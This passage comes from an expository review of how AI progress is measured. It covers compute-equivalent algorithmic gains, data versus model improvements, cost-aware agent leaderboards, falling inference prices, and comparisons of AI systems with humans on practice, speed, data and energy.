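The 352-fold figure comes from extending the fitted curves to probably more than ten thousand times the compute used in the largest experiments. If the LSTM's disadvantage grows as C^0.35, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by 25. If the exponent were a quarter larger, the factor would be 56, and if it were a quarter smaller, 11. When the team changed the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain, so the finding that they contributed most is more secure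 than the estimate of the total. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current estimate.

The LSTM may also have had poor settings. Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 how much an LSTM could gain from careful tuning, and Gundlach's team followed many of their choices. Gundlach's team used a single layer because it did better than two at both the smallest and the largest size. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or change how it varies with scale. The team's Transformer exponent, 0.093, is close to the values Porian and colleagues found, but this supports only the Transformer results.

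Finally, the experiments did not vary the training data. Loss on one fixed collection of text is a poor way to compare datasets, because a model tends to do best on text like its own training data. The factor of up to 3 for better data therefore comes from other work, and Gundlach and colleagues consider it too uncertain to include in the 3,360.

### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

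Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year by the same recipe and increases only the compute, by 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the recipe's advantage over an LSTM then grows by about 63% a year, so a 100-fold advantage becomes 163-fold after one year and about 1,150-fold after five. They assume that the recipe's advantage over a dense Transformer stays twofold, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

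In this example, the advantage over the LSTM grows without any new discovery, because each year's larger compute budget moves the comparison to a point where the curves are further apart. Both rates are correct, but someone who wants to know whether next year's recipe will be better than this year's should use a current reference, since the gain over a 2012 baseline can keep growing steadily even if there has been no progress since 2023.

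The distortion is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company uses 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOPs, so the measured gain is about 3.3. If the company instead trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOPs, matching it with the 2025 algorithms might take only 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, when compute has grown little, and concludes that their internal figures are only slightly inflated. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

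### Better models or better data

The algorithmic progress measured in these estimates may be largely progress in data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this for language models, but also cited signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, such as the growing use of Muon. A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea experimentally.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public model recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended) to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered for useful text with a trained classifier. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 FLOPs, each at its best balance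 of model size and data. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, instead of by loss.

At 10^19 FLOPs, using the newest data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and using the newest model recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. These are gains of 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold per year, respectively. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

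Their combined estimate shows more overlap than this suggests. Changing both data and recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe gives 44-fold. The new recipe therefore adds only about 1.25-fold once a model has the new data. If the recipe changes first, it gives 3.7-fold and the data then adds about fourfold. Averaging over both orders, as with Shapley values, attributes roughly 70% of the logarithmic gain to data.

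That share may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection helps them most. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes through a small, excellent collection. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times more compute in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. This result fits that view, though the comparison used different datasets and tests.

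Patel and Han also argue that many model improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. An innovation that stops a run on thousands of chips from failing may show no gain on a small run. The team mainly tuned the learning rate, so they consider the figures for model recipes more uncertain than the error bars indicate.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because much of it helps little with general multiple-choice questions. The two could have ranked differently on programming tests.

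The findings conflict less than they seem to. The largest gain from model design, the change from LSTMs to Transformers, came in 2017, two years before Patel and Han's first recipe, so their experiment did not include it. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed, so their experiments could not measure any gain from data. Architecture may well have contributed most between 2012 and 2019 and data most afterwards, at least in small models. No experiment has yet varied both architecture and data over the whole period.

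### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each on the same held-out sample of its own code, before any later training such as reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, November 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

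A constant recipe and steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. If compute grows by the same factor each year, a power law predicts that the loss falls by a little less each year. Something must have changed, but a plot of loss against release date cannot show whether it was the algorithm, the data or the growth rate of compute.

Even converting the change into compute requires the reducible loss and the scaling exponent, which the plot does not show. If the reducible loss was 1.0 and the exponent 0.1, a fall of 0.156 is equivalent to using 5.4 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it is equivalent to using 30 times. At the exponent of 0.1, the earlier fall of 0.022 a year is equivalent to only 1.25 times the compute, far less than the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute among notable models, so the slow years may need explaining as much as the fast ones.

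gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a user of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for both. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more compute in quick succession. In support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The post presents this as the explanation to beat and does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, the steep line combines a backlog of older algorithmic progress with a jump in compute, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

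Measurement problems could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer could distort comparisons between the two models, but it came too early to cause a break in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss on OpenAI's code without an equal improvement on other text.

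The series also leaves out much of what changed. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and Mowshowitz attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and likewise cautioned that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning. The two companies' curves can't be compared directly, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text.

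OpenAI could find out how much of the 2026 acceleration came from better algorithms by training a model with its 2025 recipe and data at 2026 levels of compute, then changing the data and the recipe separately. A cheaper first step would be to publish the compute and the number of training tokens for each of the 13 models.

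## What deployed AI systems score at a given cost

A finished system's score on a set of tasks, unlike a model's pretraining loss, depends partly on how much computation the system uses each time it runs. A current language model can write thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers, try a problem several times, or use tools such as a web browser. The program around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the prompts and tools and controls what happens after each response. An agent is a model and a scaffold that work through a task in many steps. The same trained model can get very different scores depending on its scaffold and how much computation it uses, so a gap between two systems' scores may not reflect a difference in their learning algorithms.

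### Repeated attempts

Suppose a system writes a correct program 20% of the time, each attempt costs $1, and an automatic test shows whether the program works. The system tries until the test passes, up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the system succeeds about 89% of the time. It makes about 4.5 attempts on average, at a cost of about $4.50.

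On a leaderboard that allows one attempt per task, the first system scores 20% and a rival scores 60%, at $4 per attempt. With up to five attempts, the first system solves 67% of tasks at an average cost of $3.36, so it is both cheaper and more accurate than the rival's single attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a system solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, it still averages 20% per attempt, but ten attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks. Errors in the checker also lower the score. If the test wrongly accepts one faulty program in twenty, ten independent attempts with a 20% success rate produce a correct final program 78% of the time instead of 89%. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the ten answers is right. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct one comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

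Where a checker exists, the gains can continue for a very long time. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, cite results for AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests. It solved almost nothing with one attempt per problem, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten best answers was correct.)

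### Simple baselines for agents

Kapoor and colleagues used this point to criticise how researchers were evaluating agents. Several papers had reported record accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with elaborate scaffolds that made the model debug its code or reflect on its mistakes. The team reran three of these agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, and compared them with much simpler strategies:

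- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times until the code passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but makes the model's output more random with each attempt.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the tests fail.

The team ran every agent five times and plotted average accuracy against average cost. Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Nearly all the money was spent on calls to the same model, GPT-4, so these ratios reflect how much each agent used the model and would hold at other prices. The results do not establish whether debugging and reflection help at all on such problems, though they may help on harder ones.

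The same paper separates the cost of designing an agent from the cost of running it. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the team searched for prompts that were short as well as effective. This cut the running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks, so for someone with only 200 questions the search would cost more than it saved.

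### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied the same approach on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 task attempts and cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, they drew the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost. They joined its points with straight lines, because a user who sends half the tasks to one agent and half to another gets the average of their costs and accuracies.

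Higher spending rarely produced the best result. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on it for seven. A very cheap model can be on the frontier with only a modest score, though. On a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. The better choice depends on whether three more correct answers in a hundred are worth about five times the cost.

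In 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark tested, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy than a lower one. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger allowances.

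The scaffold also mattered. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, with accuracies two percentage points apart. The first used GPT-5 and the second Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Claude models did better with one of the two scaffolds and OpenAI's models with the other, so a contest that made everyone use the same scaffold would favour one company's models.

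*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the leaderboard's total at 242 agent runs, which cost about $46,000, or $190 a run. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

Cost on a benchmark may not predict cost in use. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that real sessions with coding agents are often much longer than benchmark tasks, in both tokens and steps. The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues gives an example from a benchmark of questions about novels. The benchmark asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model that reads the whole book processes it only once. A system that looks up relevant passages cost half as much as that model on the benchmark. When the questions came one at a time, as they would from a reader, it cost less than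 a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy.

### ARC Prize and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, publishes a cost with each score. Its 2025 review listed a contest entry that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 a task and a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, that scored 37.6% for $2.20 a task. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's testing policy is to calculate costs from public retail prices and base each score on a single run.

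ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both.

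| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup (nearest $100) | Cost, adapted setup (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

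The setup affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. The adapted setup with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the standard setup with maximum effort, and it cost less. All twelve runs used the same trained model, so none of the difference comes from the learning algorithm.

Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting with both setups, probably because every move in a game needs another request, and a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves. The low setting scored 17.5%, half the score with no reasoning effort. This is harder to explain and may reflect how much single runs vary. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each of the twelve cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own policy.

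Comparisons that mix the two setups are misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in a different setup.

In November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Mowshowitz. The previous version's adapted score was already close to 100%, so only the standard setup could show much improvement, and its score rose from 62.7%.

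### The falling cost of a fixed score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score over time. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, so the rate isn't directly comparable with estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year.

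*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of how the price of a given score has fallen. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

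How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the benchmark and on how long ago models first reached that score. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. When models first reach a score, its cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that no competitor offers. Because the rate slows over time, an average over many scores depends on how many of them were first reached recently. An earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and benchmark.

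Other researchers get lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Two other studies build price indices that cover the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts prices for capability, speed and other features, and Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts them for capability estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores.

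| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | list price per token, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | list price per token, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (interval 1.1 to 2.4) |

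The last two rows measure something different from the first, so they don't refute it. Price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs, and the average model's price may fall more slowly than the cheapest model's. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task but could not establish one. However, those data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

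Zhu's checks also raise doubts about any estimate that holds a benchmark score fixed. A newer model may reach the same score partly because its training data included the test questions, in which case the buyer gets less ability for the lower price. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price shrank considerably under two of the three statistical methods. Benchmarks can therefore rank models consistently and still measure the differences between them poorly.

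### Why a price is a poor measure of computation

Suppose one company charges $10 per million tokens and spends $2 on computing, while a second charges $4 and spends $4. Judged by price, the second looks two and a half times as efficient, but it uses twice the resources. Outsiders usually can't convert a price into FLOPs, because companies seldom disclose their margins and many don't publish the size of their models.

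A model's price can also change while the model stays the same. According to Kapoor and colleagues, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which would have moved it a long way on any plot of accuracy against dollars. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. Zhu points out that list prices exclude discounts for large customers, requests that can wait, and text the system has already processed. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr adds that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the measured fall may be a subsidy.

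Better hardware also lowers prices, but it can explain only a small part of a 13-fold yearly fall. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an average improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Chip prices include a high margin for Nvidia.

Counting tokens avoids some of these problems. When Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the leaderboard's frontier for three of eight benchmarks, but for only one when they used dollars. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. The number of parameters a model uses per token, called its active parameters, is also an imperfect guide to cost. In 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, as for Llama 2 13B, although the two have about the same number of active parameters.

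Even an exact count of the compute used to run a model would leave out the compute used to train it. A developer can improve a small model's score without making it more expensive to run, by training it on far more text than the Chinchilla amount or training it to imitate a larger model. Both methods use more compute before deployment, so a low running cost is weak evidence of an efficient learning algorithm.

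### Should cost affect the ranking?

Buyers have to compare systems on cost as well as accuracy. A company that handles a million customer requests a month can't use a system that costs $5 a request, however accurate it is. Researchers testing a new agent design also have to control for cost, because otherwise they may credit the design with gains that come from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that buyers use current dollar prices, and that scientific comparisons of models use something more stable, such as training compute.

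People who test models for dangerous abilities have a reason to ignore cost, at least at first. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A success costs $5,000 on average, so the model would rank near the bottom for efficiency, but an attacker with $5,000 can already pay for it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a success will cost about $30 in two years, or $1,800 at Zhu's slower rate. Abilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

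However, the highest obtainable score can exaggerate the present danger. It may depend on a reliable checker and unlimited retries, whereas a real attacker might be noticed after the first failure. Knowing the cost also helps evaluators judge who could use the ability now and how long defenders have to prepare. Since nobody can run a test with an unlimited budget, any "maximum" is the score at the budget the evaluator could afford.

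A curve of score against budget gives both groups what they need. In this invented example, two systems attempt the same tasks with increasing budgets per task.

| Budget per task | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 20% |
| $10 | 60% | 45% |
| $100 | 62% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 62% | 85% |

X is the better choice for a buyer who can spend $10 a task, but a safety evaluator should worry more about Y, because its score is still rising at $1,000 and 85% is therefore only a lower limit on what it can do. A leaderboard with a fixed budget of $10 would rank X first and not show what Y can do with a larger budget. If the leaderboard listed only the best scores, the buyer would wrongly choose Y. Wu and colleagues used the area above a similar curve to measure how difficult a task is for a model.

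Evaluators can plot score against cost without spending much more than they would on a single score at the largest budget. If they record ten attempts at each task, they can calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts, much as Dodge and colleagues did for tuning trials. If they also publish the numbers of input and output tokens, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, readers can redraw the curve when prices change.

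Evaluators still have to try more than one setup. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only with the standard setup, even at the highest reasoning effort, would have concluded that it could score at most 62.7%. The adapted setup scored 99.9% and cost about $7,000 less.

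## Comparing machines with people

"Human-level" means that a program did as well on some test as some group of people, so the label depends on who those people were and where the researchers set the threshold. In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image, performed comparably to a professional games tester. They counted any score above 75% of the tester's as comparable, and DQN achieved that on 29 of 49 games. It beat the professionals on 47% of the games, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers' forecasts.

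Comparing scores alone doesn't account for what a person and a program each used to get them. The two can differ in prior experience, practice at the task, time, energy, tools, and how fast they perceive and act. A fair comparison has to state all of these for both sides. Researchers can equalise some of them, such as hours of practice, but can only describe others, such as a person's childhood experience.

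### Hours of play

The professional tester practised each Atari game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, 2016). It also stored its experience and replayed it repeatedly. Even so, it scored less than a tenth as much as the tester on Frostbite, a game about building an igloo. In an informal experiment, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched or beat the tester's score.

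Later programs scored higher but played for even longer. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) calculates that the 100 billion frames used by one of them equal almost 53 years of continuous play. The paper proposes measuring efficiency by dividing a program's score by the number of frames it trained on. This is simple but favours programs that stop early. If a program reaches half the human score after 1 million frames and the full human score after 10 million, its measured efficiency is five times higher at the first point, although the algorithm is the same.

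People also start with a lot of relevant knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and dangerous objects no longer looked dangerous. Removing such cues increased the time people took to finish from about two minutes to over 20. A reinforcement learning program did about equally well on most versions because it started with no knowledge of such objects.

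The Atari 100k benchmark, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares programs with people given the same amount of practice. A program gets 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, or about an hour and 51 minutes of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human reference is 1.

| Method | Year | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
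| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

Since 2021, programs have exceeded the human median with equal play time, and the benchmark is now more useful for comparing algorithms with one another than with people. The means are much higher than the medians because programs score many times the human reference on a few games. Even with a median of 1.29, a program could score below the human reference on half of the games.

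Programs and people also differ in ways that equal play time doesn't correct. Kaiser and colleagues chose these 26 games because existing programs could already learn them. This excludes games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and people did far better than the programs Lake and colleagues discuss. Researchers have spent years tuning algorithms on the same games, but comparisons don't count that work as practice. The programs also use more compute to learn from less data. BBF updates its network eight times per action, or about 800,000 times in two hours of play. The human reference score comes from a tester with two hours of practice, which is a much lower standard than a world record.

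### Speed of perception and action

The best-known attempt to remove a program's speed advantage involved StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had won all ten matches against two professionals. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, while one of its opponents averaged 390.

Critics, including the blogger Aleksi Pietikäinen, replied that the average was misleading. During battles AlphaStar had bursts of over 1,000 actions a minute, all precisely aimed, whereas a person's count includes many redundant clicks. AlphaStar could also take in the whole visible map at once, while people have to move the camera to see more than one screenful. A new version that had to move the camera lost a live match to one of the same professionals.

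DeepMind then placed stricter limits on the program. The version that Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2019 used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five-second period. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute. But one AlphaStar action can combine selecting a unit, choosing an order and pointing to a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions, so the limit is up to 792 a minute on the scale used for people. The rule also allows all 22 actions to fall within a single second. A professional player approved the restrictions, but AlphaStar still had a different view of the game, because it received a list of units and their properties instead of having to recognise them on a screen.

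The rules also did not limit practice. AlphaStar first learned from almost a million recorded human games and then played against copies of itself. DeepMind said that agents in the January version had each experienced up to 200 years of play. The result is good evidence that AlphaStar's strategy was strong without extreme speed, but not that AlphaStar was sample-efficient.

### Words heard and tokens read

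The gap in experience is larger for language. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman (2022) estimate from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's recordings of American families that a child is exposed to 3 to 11 million words a year. By age ten, that adds up to 30 to 110 million words, or roughly 40 to 145 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. Microsoft AI's 2026 model processed 30 trillion tokens in its main training phase, about 200,000 to 750,000 times as many.

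The range for children is uncertain. Hart and Risley recorded only 42 families for an hour a month, and the estimate depends on whether it includes speech that a child only overhears. But no plausible correction would close a gap of five orders of magnitude. The model and the child also learned different things. The model's tokens included computer code, mathematics and many languages, so a developer who wanted only a ten-year-old's English would need far fewer. The BabyLM contest tests how well models can learn language from about as many words as a child receives.

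Children also see, touch and act, and vision alone adds a lot of data. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006), extrapolating from guinea pigs, estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 72 terabytes from each eye. At four bytes per token, the model's 30 trillion tokens are 120 terabytes, so by this measure the child and the model have received similar amounts of data.

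Counting what children see as training data does not show that children and models learn equally efficiently. Successive moments of vision are highly repetitive, most of what a child sees has little to do with language, and blind children also learn to speak. Still, it seems possible to learn some early words from a child's own experience without much built-in knowledge. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

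### Energy

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the 100 watts the whole body uses at rest. Over 20 years, the brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours and the whole body about 17,500. David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times the brain's 20-year total. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At that rating, the chips alone used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or about 6,200 times the brain's total.

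A developer can copy a trained model, so many users can share the energy used to train it, whereas every person has to grow up separately. If a million people use Llama, each one's share of the training energy is about 22 kilowatt-hours. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. For a page of routine text, the model probably uses less energy than a human writer, although long reasoning can use much more energy than the median request.

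### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

People may need little experience because evolution has already done much of the learning, an argument Anthony Zador made in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn. Zador suggested that training a neural network corresponds to evolution as well as to learning within a lifetime, so a network's entire training shouldn't be compared with one person's childhood alone.

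Zador also explained why the genome cannot encode a trained brain connection by connection. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is a little over 10^11, so a full wiring list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is roughly 1/600,000 of what the list would need. It must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

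Opponents conclude from the same numbers that evolution supplies something very unlike a pretrained network, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the weights of Microsoft AI's model take up nearly two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that most of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. In this view, genes supply the learning algorithm, the architecture and some innate drives, much as an engineer does before training begins.

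In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues supported Zador's position by showing that a small set of rules can encode much of a trained network's ability. They compressed the weights of several networks by orders of magnitude, and the networks rebuilt from the compressed form sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training. The study tested artificial networks on standard tasks, so it does not show how many skills human genes transmit.

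The amount of compute attributed to human learning depends heavily on whether it includes evolution. In a 2020 report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOPs while growing up, and that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41. Microsoft AI used about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs in its main training phase, which is about six times the estimate for growing up and less than a thousand-trillionth of the estimate for evolution. Both estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

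Evolution should count toward the human total if the question is how much searching it takes to produce a capable learner from nothing. But then the machine's total should include the researchers' failed designs, which training totals leave out. If the question is how quickly an existing learner picks up a new task, it makes sense to compare an adult with a pretrained model and let both use what they already know.

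### Research with equal chip time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well people and language models choose experiments in AI research, using eight tasks such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The participant described each experiment in words. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, without knowing whether the participant was a person or a model. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

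The 24 human experts had done research related to their tasks, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Like a compute-equivalent gain, this ratio compares the compute needed to reach the same score, so it does not mean the model's final results were 2.3 times as good.

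Some of the remaining differences favoured the people. The model's figure is an average over repeated attempts, while the baseline is the best human attempt at each task. Each expert attempt also cost more, at $9,123 compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, counting chips, model use and salaries.

Other differences favoured the model. The budget did not count the model's thinking, so it could generate as many tokens as the time allowed. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, although many researchers now would. They also had to work through an unfamiliar assistant instead of writing their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether this arrangement made a model perform worse and found that Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote the code itself (0.80 times the human baseline, against 0.84 with the assistant), but they did not run the same check with people.

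The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The experts had never tried this version, so nobody knows how much their scores would have fallen. They might have done better than the model, since the strongest of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

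### Diagnosis with and without reference books

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references, so the comparison depends partly on which resources they are allowed to use.

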